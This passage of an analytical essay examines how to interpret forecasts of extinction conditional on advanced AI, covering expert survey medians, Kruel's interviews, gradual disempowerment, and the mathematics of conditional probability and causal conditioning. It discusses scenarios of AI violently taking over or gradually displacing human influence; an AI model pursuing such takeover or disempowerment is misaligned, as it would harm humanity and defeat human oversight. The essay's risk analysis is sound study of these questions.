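The study defined existential catastrophe without referring to values. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but nobody could confirm such a collapse until the million years had passed.

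The researchers also asked about a broader list of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next 1,000 years. The list included extinction, a 50% fall in the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| An outcome on the broader list before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
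| One between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| One between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtracted the last row from 100% and reported that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years and the sceptics 30%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics. The two methods give different results because medians from separate questions don't have to add up to 100%. Either way, the groups are much closer than on existential catastrophe by 2100, where the concerned figure is about 167 times the sceptical one. The groups still disagreed somewhat, since at least three quarters of the concerned group gave "none of them" a lower probability than the median sceptic did.

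With the deadline still at 2100, the broader list of outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to less than 5, but widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 27. Extending the period then brings the totals close together, because the sceptics placed most of the risk after 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Some participants said they would not necessarily consider this displacement bad.

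The groups disagreed most about human extinction, particularly when no human misuse was involved. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. Asking only about that outcome would have made the sceptics look like the more concerned group.

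The outcomes on the broader list were mutually exclusive, so readers can add up a forecaster's probabilities for whichever ones they themselves consider catastrophic. But some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which didn't fit any of the questions neatly. The list also had no item for disempowerment without a large fall in population or well-being, so the future Dyer imagined, in which machines rule and people thrive on new planets, would count as "none of them".

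## If humans will be transformed anyway, what can safety work change?

Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance if their civilisation lasted long enough. Someone who agrees with him can think it very likely that machines will replace humanity without expecting any engineer to make a mistake. This leads to an objection to Kruel's question:

1. Advanced technology will eventually transform humans into something else or replace them.
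2. This will happen whether or not people do safety work, meaning research and rules intended to stop AI from harming people.
3. A high P(extinction | self-modifying AI) is therefore little evidence that AI will go wrong, and safety work can't achieve much.

Loveland made much of this argument when he told Kruel that his 95% covered replacement "not just by bad AI, but just by generalized evolution". He thought it "a natural sequence" that AI leads to superior artificial minds, and that humans then evolve into artificial life or give way to it, depending on how fast the change is. "In this sense", he added, "all AI is badly done AI". Kruel had asked about extinction given badly done AI, but if all AI is badly done, that condition covers every AI project. Loveland's figure would then be the same for a careful project as for a careless one, so nobody can use it to estimate how much difference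 care would make.

When Kruel asked whether people should figure out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI, Loveland answered, "It is important to try. I do not think it can be done."

Gacs was closer to the second premise. He called making AI provably friendly "an impossible task", because AI is not a separate development that governments can regulate the way they regulate research on infectious bacteria. Dyer doubted that built-in rules would protect anyone for long, since robots would remove the rules when they designed new versions of themselves. But he thought some precautions could work, because people who controlled a robot factory's energy and materials could shut it down.

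The objection also came up in the LessWrong comments on these interviews. Ozkural wrote that he would prefer humans to "remain at the helm". Another reader replied that the first mammals no doubt wished for the same thing and in a sense got it, although many of their descendants look nothing like those mouse-like creatures.

Loveland's high figure was unusual among Kruel's respondents. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) concludes that most of them seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Kruel also interviewed the AI researchers Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, presents their answers as reassuring. But a respondent can give a low probability of extinction, as Gacs did, and still accept the first premise.

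### Would human values change just as much without AI?

The economist Robin Hanson applies the objection to values. He answers the common fear that future AIs will want very different things from us by saying that our human descendants will too. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that people have eagerly changed their values about work, family, death and international relations. If this continues for centuries, our descendants may care about things we would find pointless or repugnant, even if nobody builds an advanced AI.

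Hanson expects machines to outcompete humans for jobs, but he doesn't see why this should make the drift in values much worse, because human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. An AI could in principle have any values, but he expects early AIs to take over roles humans used to fill, which would keep them fairly close to us. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the special fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change, which grows because we know so little about future AIs.

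*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that anyone who assumes AIs will be far less aligned with us than our human descendants must also believe that those descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster. It asks readers how sure they are of that. It is fair to ask for a comparison between the chance that human successors kill their predecessors and the chance that artificial ones do. If the two are about equal, a high P(extinction | self-modifying AI) does not single out AI as the problem.

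There are good reasons to think they aren't equal. Human children share their parents' biology, which probably limits how far their values can drift, and most grow up attached to the people who raised them. An AI might have neither connection. Values can also change enormously without anyone dying. For example, most grandparents who disapprove of how their grandchildren live are in no danger from them. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the fear that the distant future will lack what we value than against the fear of a massacre. One commenter on *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* similarly objected that a superhuman AI could end humanity, as humans have eliminated many less intelligent species, and that people can expect this and still welcome new technology in general.

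A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* caricatures Hanson's view as saying that since we can't preserve our values, we should be "pretty ok with being murdered by SquiggleBots in the next decade". (A SquiggleBot is an imaginary machine with a worthless goal.) The reply was that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human traits even after becoming very strange. The same commenter accepted that value drift isn't specific to AI, but thought AI makes it urgent because everything would change much faster.

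Hanson accepts that faster change can matter, but only to people whose concern extends a moderate distance into the future. Suppose that human values would drift beyond anything we could endorse in 1,000 years without AI and in 100 years with it (the figures in this and later examples are again invented). Someone who cares only about the next 20 years loses nothing to the faster change, while someone who cares about the next 500 loses 400 of them. Someone who cares equally about the next million years loses almost all of them either way. The 900 years lost to faster change are less than 0.1% of that total, though they span about thirty generations.

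Hanson can hold these views and still think safety work is useful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says it is usually better to wait until a problem has taken a substantial form, because people who save their resources will have more to work with later. He allows for exceptions, such as an unusually early chance to influence events, and says the dispute is mostly about whether AI is such an exception. According to notes published by AI Impacts, he also thinks that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI risk. These claims about when to do the work and how many people should do it would make little sense if the work could never change anything. His case for waiting gets weaker as the problems become easier to observe.

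### Could humans lose control without a takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less and less bargaining power.

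The losses could reinforce each other. A company that makes its money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour more automation. Those rules increase AI's share of the economy, and AI-made news and entertainment may meanwhile change what people think is normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could eventually become irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

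Their argument is also a problem for Hanson. Generations of humans live together fairly peacefully partly because they need each other. Institutions that no longer depended on human labour would have less reason to protect the people who used to provide it.

But *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't support the objection's second premise as stated. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers and their customers would still face pressure to automate. They call for other kinds of work, including ways to measure how much influence humans still have, limits on the influence of AI, and research on how to keep whole institutions working for people. If they are right, a researcher could succeed completely at one kind of safety work and still have only a modest effect on the total risk.

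Suppose that AI violently takes over in 300 of 1,000 futures, and that humans gradually lose their influence in 60% of the other 700. Now suppose that better technical methods reduce the takeovers to 50, but humans still gradually lose their influence in 60% of the remaining futures. The third row of the table adds reforms that reduce that share to 30%.

| Work done | Violent takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Total |
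|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 420 | 720 |
| Technical methods | 50 | 570 | 620 |
| Technical methods and reforms | 50 | 285 | 335 |

The technical methods prevent 250 takeovers, but the total falls by only 100 because humans still lose their influence gradually in 150 of those futures. Gradual losses therefore become more common, just as deaths from cancer rise when doctors get better at treating heart disease. Someone who looked only at the column for gradual losses could easily conclude that the technical work had made things worse.

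### Why the total can hide the benefit

The second premise could mean that humans will be transformed in some way whatever anyone does, or that even the form and date of the transformation are fixed. Loveland's "natural sequence" supports at most the weaker claim, but the conclusion about safety work requires the stronger one.

Suppose that without safety work there is a 50% chance that AI replaces humans destructively and a 45% chance of a transformation that people accept, such as the gradual replacement Shiller recommends. With safety work, the chances are 10% and 80%. No biological humans remain after either outcome, so both count as extinction in the strict sense.

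| | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive replacement | 50% | 10% |
| Accepted transformation | 45% | 80% |
| Neither | 5% | 10% |
| Probability of extinction | 95% | 90% |

The work reduces the chance of destructive replacement by 40 percentage points, or four fifths, although the chance of extinction falls only from 95% to 90%. Someone who asks only about extinction may decide that the work is hardly worth doing. That conclusion doesn't follow from the weaker premise, because the work greatly changes how humans are likely to disappear, even though they very probably disappear in both columns.

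The total probability of extinction can also fall while a violent end becomes more likely. If governments banned voluntary enhancement and secret military projects replaced open research, destructive replacement could rise to 60% and accepted transformation could fall to 20%. The probability of extinction would then be 80%, down from the original 95%.

People who disagree about whether peaceful replacement is bad can put their own values into the comparison. Count a destructive replacement as a loss of 1 and an accepted transformation as a loss of w, where 0 means that it is no loss at all and 1 means that it is just as bad. In percentage points, the benefit of the work is:

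(50 + 45w) − (10 + 80w) = 40 − 35w

The benefit is 40 points if w is 0, 22.5 points if w is 0.5, and 5 points if w is 1, where peaceful replacement is considered exactly as bad as slaughter. With these figures, the work does harm only if w is above about 1.14, which means considering peaceful replacement worse than slaughter.

The example doesn't show that real safety work is this effective. If the work changed the chances only from 50% and 45% to 49% and 46%, it would have achieved very little, and the total would still be 95%. Readers can't tell from the 95% alone how much the work achieved.

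### What should the number be compared with?

To find out how much AI adds to the probability of an outcome, a forecaster needs an estimate for the same outcome over the same period without AI. To find out how much safety work reduces it, they need one estimate with the work and one without:

- Difference made by the AI: P(E | A) − P(E | not A)
- Difference made by the work: P(E | A, no safety work) − P(E | A, safety work)

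In the 1,000 futures from the earlier examples, 40 of the 400 with the AI end in extinction (10%), and so do 20 of the 600 without it (about 3.3%). The difference is roughly 6.7 percentage points, not the full 10.

Loveland gave no figures for comparison. His phrase "generalized evolution" suggests that humans might disappear even without AI, in which case AI adds little to the probability. But he also described AI as the first step in the sequence, which could mean that AI accounts for nearly all of it. His 95% is compatible with either reading.

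The researcher interviewed by AI Impacts put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 85%. This is a forecast for the actual world, so it should already account for the safety work the researcher expects people to do. Without that work, the chance might be 99%, which would make the work quite valuable, or it might still be 85%, which would make the work useless.

Two probabilities of extinction are comparable only if "extinction" means the same thing in both. Suppose someone compares a 50% chance of destructive replacement with AI to a 90% chance of gradual transformation without it. If both are counted as extinction, AI seems to reduce the risk, but the two figures describe different events. Even when the outcomes match, the difference between two conditional probabilities may not be the effect of choosing to do safety work, since careful projects may differ from careless ones in other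 ways.

### Does it matter when it happens, and who agrees?

Safety work could also change when humans are replaced. Suppose humans have a 95% chance of eventually being replaced whatever anyone does, but safety work reduces the chance of this happening by 2100 from 60% to 15%. An estimate without a deadline would be 95% with or without that work. Answers to Kruel's later question, which has a limit of 100 years, would reflect most of the difference. The objection is therefore much stronger against an "ultimately" figure like Loveland's than against an estimate for this century.

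For the people involved, the date can matter as much as the outcome. A child born in 2026 could live a full life before a transformation that begins in 2100, when they would be 74. *Unpicking Extinction*, a summary of the debate by a writer researching "de-facto extinction via evolution", concludes that what we leave behind matters and also discusses the timing of extinction. Delay may not be a benefit, though, if Shiller is right that artificial successors would have much better lives, because delaying the transformation by a century would postpone those lives too.

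Consent is harder to specify. A company may automate a department to keep up with its competitors, and its customers may choose the cheaper service that results. Everyone can agree to their own part without anyone agreeing to humans losing control. Gacs described people yielding decisions to machines in this way, and Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same process in institutions. It would be a stretch to call the outcome an accepted transformation just because no one was forced into any step.

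Asking people afterwards whether they approve doesn't solve this. In The Jim Rutt Show interview, Hanson says that value changes typically come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust those stories. Even if 90% of people in 2100 approved of what humanity had become, 90% of people today might have rejected it. A forecaster has to specify whose approval counts and when.

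One possible rule is that a majority of the people alive when the transformation begins must approve it, and that anyone who refuses may go on living and having children as before. If the right to refuse is real and enough people use it, biological humans survive and the future doesn't count as extinction, so the total probability of extinction may not stay high. Suppose this happens in half of the 80% of futures with an accepted transformation. The probability of extinction with safety work then falls from 90% to 50%, made up of 40% from accepted transformations that leave no biological humans and 10% from destructive ones.

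### When does the objection succeed?

The objection succeeds if safety work changes neither the kind of transformation nor its date. This could happen if competition is so strong that all developers abandon a precaution as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage. It could also happen if companies would do the same work anyway, perhaps because customers won't buy an unreliable product. In that case the precautions might be very effective, but a separate safety project would add nothing.

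One safety project can fail to change what happens to humans while another succeeds. A new method for making an AI obey its owner might do nothing about the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while a law that keeps certain decisions in human hands might slow that loss by decades. An argument that all safety work is futile would have to show that neither kind of work can change how or when humans are replaced. Loveland's belief that provable friendliness is unattainable doesn't establish this, because work that falls well short of a proof could still make a violent replacement less likely.

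## When does the mathematics fix a conditional probability?

Comparing the risk with and without safety work makes sense only if conditional probabilities such as P(extinction | self-modifying AI) have values. This one has a value for anyone who gives self-modifying AI a probability above zero, which follows in a few steps from the axioms of probability that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933.

### Kolmogorov's axioms

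Kolmogorov starts with a set of possibilities, such as the 1,000 imagined futures, and a family of events. If an event is in the family, the event that it doesn't happen must be too. If every event on a list is in the family, the event that at least one of them happens must be too, even if the list is endless. These two rules imply that if A and E are in the family, so is "A and E".

The last ingredient is a function P that gives every event in the family a number, following three rules:

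1. No event has a probability below 0.
2. The set of all possibilities has a probability of 1.
3. If no two events on a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is endless.

For example, suppose the chance that somebody first builds the AI next year is 10%, the chance for the year after is 5%, and it keeps halving each year. By the third rule, the chance that anybody ever builds it is 20%. These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below.

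A conditional probability should satisfy a simple equation. The chance of getting both the AI and extinction is the chance of the AI multiplied by the chance of extinction given the AI:

P(E | A) × P(A) = P(E and A)

When P(A) is above zero, the equation P(E | A) × P(A) = P(E and A) has exactly one solution, which is the value the ratio formula gives. For example, if P(A) is 0.4 and P(E and A) is 0.04, then P(E | A) must be 0.1. If P(A) is zero, P(E and A) must be zero too, because every future with both the AI and extinction is a future with the AI. The equation then becomes P(E | A) × 0 = 0, which is true for any value of P(E | A), so it gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 95%.

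P(E | A) is defined however small P(A) is, as long as P(A) isn't zero. If someone puts the probability of the AI at one in a million, and the probability of the AI followed by extinction at one in five million, their P(E | A) is 20%. Raising the second figure to one in two million would raise P(E | A) to 50%, so the result is sensitive to small errors, but it is still a single definite value.

P(E | A) can still be defined when E, the event in front of the bar, has probability zero. Hayes answered "Zero", which is a valid value for P(E | A) if he thought somebody might build the AI.

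The axioms don't tell anyone which function P to have, or which futures a vague phrase like "self-modifying AI" covers.

### Loosemore's answer

When Kruel asked Loosemore for the probability of extinction, he replied, "The question is loaded, and I reject the premises." He gave a 90% chance of AI matching humans at science and engineering by 2025, and thought that a well-designed one would almost certainly be able to make itself vastly superhuman within five years. But he ruled out an AI that was both intelligent enough to improve itself and designed in a way that made it impossible to prove anything about its motivation.

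His P(E | A) depends on what he took the condition to be and how sure he was:

- If A requires both properties and he was certain that they can't occur together, his P(A) is zero and the ratio formula gives no value.
- If A also covers limited programs that modify themselves, his P(A) is above zero and his P(E | A) is close to zero, because he thought such programs were harmless.
- If A requires both properties and he was only very confident, his P(E | A) has a value and could be high. With a P(A) of 0.1% and a P(E and A) of 0.05%, it would be 50%.

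Recording his answer as 0% without asking him more would therefore be a mistake. He could have thought that an intelligent AI with an unstable design would be extremely dangerous and still have been certain that nobody would ever build one.

### Zero probability without impossibility

On the first reading, Loosemore's zero means he thought something couldn't happen. But an event can have a probability of zero and still be possible. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, gives the example of an infinitely fine dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Its chance of landing in any stretch of the line equals the length of that stretch. A single point has no length, so the chance of hitting it is zero, yet the dart is certain to hit some point.

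However we assign probabilities to the points on a line, most points must have a probability of zero. At most n mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of at least 1/n. For example, at most ten can each have a probability of at least 1/10. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some n, so we could put all the points with positive probability into a single numbered list. Even an endless list would leave out most of the points on a line, so those points must have a probability of zero.

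Time is usually treated as a line too. If somebody might finish the AI at any moment this century and no single moment is especially likely, the chance that they finish it at exactly noon on 1 January 2050 is zero. The ratio formula then gives no value for the probability of extinction given that they finish it at that moment, although the question seems reasonable.

A forecaster can often solve this problem by widening the condition slightly. They could ask about the minute around noon, which has a positive probability, then about the second around noon, and see what value P(E | A) approaches as the interval shrinks. But different ways of widening a condition can lead to different values.

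### One condition with two answers

Suppose a dangerous AI capability and the safeguard against it both arrive this century. Let X be the date of the capability and Y the date of the safeguard, on a scale where the century runs from 0 to 1. Each date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the century, and neither affects the other. If the two arrive at exactly the same moment, what is the chance that they arrive in the second half?

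Each pair of dates is a point in a square, with X along the bottom and Y up the side, and the probability of any region is its area. The condition X = Y is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line has no area, so the condition has probability zero.

One way to widen it is to require the *difference* between the dates to be less than a small number d. This gives a band of constant width around the diagonal. The two triangles outside the band have a total area of (1 − d)², so the area of the band is 1 − (1 − d)², or 2d − d². The pairs with both dates in the second half of the century are in the top right quarter of the square, whose sides are 1/2. The same subtraction there gives 1/4 − (1/2 − d)², or d − d². The conditional probability is therefore:

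(d − d²) / (2d − d²) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

As d shrinks to zero, this approaches **1/2**.

Another way is to require the *ratio* Y/X to be close to 1, so that the earlier date is more than 1 − d times the later one. This gives two thin triangles, one on each side of the diagonal, which start from a point at the bottom left and get wider towards the top right. Each has an area of d/2, so together they have an area of d. The part with both dates in the first half of the century is a half-size copy of the whole shape, so it has a quarter of the area, d/4. A few pairs have one date in each half, and they cover an area of d² / (4(1 − d)). Subtracting both parts from d and dividing what remains by d gives the conditional probability:

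3/4 − d / (4(1 − d))

As d shrinks to zero, this approaches **3/4**.

| d | Using the difference | Using the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 74.7% |
| 0.001 | 49.97% | 74.97% |

Both calculations are correct. With d at 0.01, the first method includes any two dates less than a year apart, whenever they occur. The second includes dates up to about five weeks apart around year 10 and up to about eleven months apart around year 90, so it includes more late pairs than early ones. Making d smaller shrinks all these gaps in proportion, so the bias towards late dates remains.

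The ratio method's answer also depends on the year from which the forecaster counts. For a century that begins in 2000, counting from 1900 instead of 2000 changes the answer from 75% to about 58%. Dates have no natural zero, so this is a good reason to prefer the difference method for them. But people often compare levels of capability or computing power by their ratio, and the ratio method might be more natural there.

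This is a version of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which is usually stated for a random point on a sphere. Easwaran works through the original in *Conditional Probabilities*. On any line of longitude, the third nearest the equator is as long as the third nearest the poles. But a thin wedge between two lines of longitude is much wider at the equator, so shrinking the wedge gives a 50% chance that the point is in the equatorial third and only about 13% that it is in the polar third. If we turn the globe so that the same line lies along the equator and shrink a thin belt around it instead, the two thirds are equally likely.

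### Kolmogorov's conditioning on a variable

Kolmogorov knew about the paradox. His solution was to define conditional probability relative to a variable, such as the gap between the two dates, rather than for a single condition like X = Y. A rule assigns the event a conditional probability for every value the variable could take. These probabilities must average to the event's ordinary probability when each is weighted by how likely its value is.

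In the example, the ordinary probability that both dates fall in the second half is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. For a gap g of less than half a century, the rule gives (1/2 − g) / (1 − g), which is 1/2 when there is no gap and 1/3 when the gap is 25 years. For gaps of half a century or more, it gives zero. The average over all possible gaps is 25%.

If the variable is instead the earlier date divided by the later one, the rule for a ratio r above 1/2 is 1 − 1/(4r²). This gives 3/4 when the dates are equal, and it also averages to 25%. Both rules are correct, so a conditional probability with a condition like this depends on the outcome, the condition, and the set of alternatives the condition comes from.

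Some statisticians find this unacceptable. They argue that someone who learns that X = Y should be able to work out what follows without knowing which alternatives it was compared with. Easwaran replies that the alternatives matter even in simple problems. In his example, two of three prisoners will be executed in the morning. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 concludes that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, since the survivor must be either him or prisoner 2.

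He is wrong because he has learned that the guard named prisoner 1, and the guard could have named prisoner 2 instead. If prisoner 3 is the survivor, the guard could name either of the others, and we can assume he picks each half the time. If prisoner 2 is the survivor, the guard has to name prisoner 1. The guard is therefore twice as likely to name prisoner 1 if prisoner 2 survives as if prisoner 3 does, so prisoner 3's chance of surviving is still 1/3.

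This reply is convincing for evidence from an experiment or an instrument, where the possible results are known in advance. Nobody could observe that two technologies arrived at exactly the same moment, but they might learn from a calendar that both arrived on the same day, and a calendar measures differences. The reply is less helpful when somebody just asks about X = Y, as Kruel might have done by email, because the question doesn't come with a set of alternatives.

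Even when we condition on a variable, the averaging requirement alone never fixes the answer for a single value, such as a gap of exactly zero, because changing that answer doesn't change the average. Mathematicians usually choose the rule that changes smoothly from one value to the next, which works here. Easwaran sees no good reason to believe that a smooth rule always exists.

It doesn't help Loosemore either. If the variable is whether A is true, he gives "yes" a weight of zero, so any probability of extinction given "yes" leaves the average unchanged.

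### Popper's and Rényi's alternatives

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each proposed starting with conditional probabilities instead of deriving them from unconditional ones. The equation P(E | A) × P(A) = P(E and A) then becomes a constraint on the probabilities, and P(E | A) can have a value even when P(A) is zero.

In Popper's system, every sentence can serve as a condition. Given a contradiction, every sentence has probability 1, including the contradiction's denial. But a sentence with probability zero need not have this effect, and when it doesn't, a person can have ordinary probabilities conditional on it.

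For a language with finitely many basic sentences, we can picture this as a ranked list of probability functions. To find P(E | A), a person uses the first function on the list that gives A a positive probability. Loosemore's first function might represent his own theory, on which nobody can build the dangerous kind of AI. His second might represent what he would believe if that theory were wrong. If the second function gives A a probability of 50%, and gives A and extinction together a probability of 15%, then his P(E | A) is 15/50, or 30%.

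That 30% comes entirely from his fallback opinion. Popper's axioms allow him to have one but don't determine what it should be. If he has no fallback because he considers A a contradiction, then extinction and survival both have a probability of 1 given A, so these probabilities are useless.

Rényi restricts which events can serve as conditions. His 1955 theory allows some with zero probability, but his later theory excludes the interesting cases, where a condition has zero probability given a larger condition that contains it. His main aim was to help with a different problem, that of treating all whole numbers as equally likely. No ordinary probability function can do this, because the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity. But given that the number is between 1 and 10, each of the ten can have a probability of 1/10. Rényi's theory allows these conditional probabilities without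 requiring an unconditional probability.

A third approach, due to Bruno de Finetti and Lester Dubins, gives one value for every condition that contains at least one possibility, however anyone describes it. But it guarantees Kolmogorov's third rule only for finite lists. A person might then know before an experiment that every possible result would raise their probability for some claim, which seems a strange way to learn from evidence. The proof that such conditional probability functions exist also relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without showing how to construct them.

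| Approach | Both technologies arrive at once (X = Y) | Loosemore is certain that A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio formula | No value | No value |
| Kolmogorov, using a variable | 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the variable | Any value fits |
| Popper | A value the person must supply | A value the person must supply, or 1 for everything if A is a contradiction |
| Rényi, 1955 | A value the person must supply, if the theory admits the condition | The same |
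| Rényi, later | No value | No value |
| De Finetti and Dubins | One value, which the person must supply | One value, which the person must supply, if A contains any possibilities |

### Hájek's objection to the ratio formula

Textbooks often define conditional probability by the ratio formula, which Hájek thinks is a mistake. People talked about how likely one thing is given another long before anyone wrote down the formula, so the formula is an attempt to describe an existing idea and can be wrong. Hájek argues that it is wrong whenever a conditional probability has an obvious value but the formula gives none.

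Some of Hájek's examples have a condition with zero probability. The equator has no area, so a random point on the Earth's surface has zero probability of lying on it. But if the point does lie on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Similarly, someone who has seen a die land on an odd number gives "even" a probability of zero, but Hájek thinks they should still say that the probability of "even", given "even", is 1.

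In other examples, the condition has no probability at all. If Joe tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is 1/2. You can know this without having an opinion on whether Joe will toss it, or even knowing who Joe is. Something similar happened in some of Kruel's interviews. Gacs wouldn't give the full set of dates Kruel wanted for human-level AI, and thought that future events would not settle the question in that form. He still put the probability of extinction given the AI near 1%. He may have judged that directly, without first assigning a value to P(A).

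Easwaran accepts some of these examples and rejects others. He thinks probabilities conditional on something already ruled out have no clear meaning and no use. Nobody updates on a result they have ruled out. If it happens anyway, they first have to give up their certainty, and the useful probabilities are the ones they hold afterward. If somebody built the AI that Loosemore thought impossible, Loosemore would have to abandon his theory before he could estimate the danger.

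When a condition's probability is missing or imprecise, Easwaran suggests representing a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. Each function might give a different chance that Joe tosses the coin, but they can all give 1/2 for heads if he does. Hájek, who had anticipated this reply, objects that it adds something to the ratio formula, and that refusing to give a probability is different from having a very wide range of them. His objection seems right if the formula is meant as a definition, but it matters less to a forecaster, who can still use the set to check whether an answer is consistent.

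Easwaran thinks the strongest examples have infinitely many possibilities, such as the point on the equator. Some philosophers try to save the formula by giving the equator an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero. Dividing half of that infinitesimal by the whole gives the expected 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say exactly which infinitesimal it is.

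Fitelson and Hájek (2017) point out in *Declarations of independence* that zero-probability conditions also cause a problem for the usual definition of independence. It counts two events as independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If P(A) is zero, both quantities are zero whatever E is, so A and E count as independent. Loosemore would therefore have to call extinction independent of the AI, even if he were certain that the AI would kill everyone if it could exist. Fitelson and Hájek recommend using a theory like Popper's instead.

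In the ordinary case, where P(A) and P(E and A) are both precise and P(A) is above zero, Hájek agrees that the conditional probability has to equal their ratio. He denies only that conditional probability *means* this ratio.

### Which forecasts are affected?

The difficulty affects forecasts that depend on an exact date or an exact level of capability. A forecaster can nearly always avoid it by using a range. In the example with the two technologies, the chance that they arrive within a month of each other is about 0.17%. Because that chance is positive, the ratio formula applies, and it gives a 49.98% chance that both arrive in the second half of the century. Someone who compared the dates by their ratio instead would be asking about a different range, and the wording would make that clear.

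People who are completely certain that the condition is false can decline to answer, as Loosemore did, or say what they would believe if they turned out to be wrong. The second response is more informative, but readers need to know that it describes a fallback opinion.

Kruel's question has neither problem for most people. It conditions on somebody creating the AI, not on their creating it at a particular instant. Once the events are specific, anyone who gives the AI's creation even a one-in-a-billion chance, and has a probability that the AI is created and extinction follows, has exactly one P(E | A).

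## Does "given" mean learning that the AI exists or deciding to build it?

The ratio formula tells someone how likely extinction is if they learn that somebody has created the AI. People often want the answer to a different question, which they would put in almost the same words. "Given the AI" has at least three readings:

- A person learns that somebody has built the AI, perhaps from the morning news.
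- A person brings the AI about, as a company would by deciding to build it.
- A person knows that nobody built the AI and supposes that somebody had, as a historian might when looking back on a century without it.

The blogger Dynomight illustrates the first two with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so learning that a stranger has a high level should lower your estimate of their risk of death. But people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner, and fewer of them smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin might reduce the risk of death a little.

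### One AI, three probabilities

Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments regulate AI strongly. Somebody builds the AI with probability 20% under strong regulation and 80% without it. If they do build it, extinction follows with probability 5% under strong regulation and 25% without it. These figures are invented, like those in the examples below. In 1,000 equally likely futures, they give:

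| | Futures | Futures with the AI | Extinctions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regulation | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| No strong regulation | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 105 |

Of the 500 futures with the AI, 105 end in extinction, so P(E | A) is 21% for someone who learns that the AI exists. This figure partly reflects what the AI's existence implies about regulation. Only 100 of those 500 futures have strong regulation, so learning that the AI exists lowers the probability of strong regulation from 50% to 20%.

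Now suppose a secret laboratory builds the AI regardless of how strong regulation is. All 1,000 futures then contain the AI, and half still have strong regulation. Extinction follows in 5% of those 500 futures (25) and in 25% of the other 500 (125), for a total of 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(E | do(A)) for this second kind of probability. To calculate it, a forecaster starts with a model of what causes what, removes the influences that normally determine whether A happens, makes A true, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Here that means removing the effect of regulation on whether anyone builds the AI, but keeping its effect on how dangerous the AI is. If R stands for strong regulation, the two calculations are:

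P(E | A) = P(E | A and R) × P(R | A) + P(E | A and not R) × P(not R | A)
= 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.21

P(E | do(A)) = P(E | A and R) × P(R) + P(E | A and not R) × P(not R)
= 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.15

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The second works because regulation is the only thing in the example that affects both whether the AI is built and how dangerous it is. If an arms race also affected both, the forecaster would have to include it.

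The historian's question has a third answer, 9%. Of the 500 futures in which nobody builds the AI, 400 have strong regulation and 100 don't. If somebody had built it anyway, with the regulations unchanged, extinction would have followed in 5% of the 400 and 25% of the 100, which is 45 of the 500 futures. The probability is lower because a century without the AI probably had strong regulation.

Two people who answer 21% and 15% may therefore agree about everything in the example. The difference would disappear if regulation had no effect on whether anybody built the AI. It would reverse if companies preferred to build where the rules were strict, because learning that the AI exists would then be evidence of strong regulation.

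P(E | do(A)) is also ambiguous, because there is more than one way to bring A about. A company might build the AI by evading the regulators, or by first persuading the government to repeal the rules. Repeal would put every future in the unregulated group and raise the probability of extinction to 25%. Pearl's notation represents an action that changes A and affects other things only through A. Few real decisions meet this condition, so a forecaster should say which action they have in mind.

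### Why P(E | A) is not the probability of an "if" sentence

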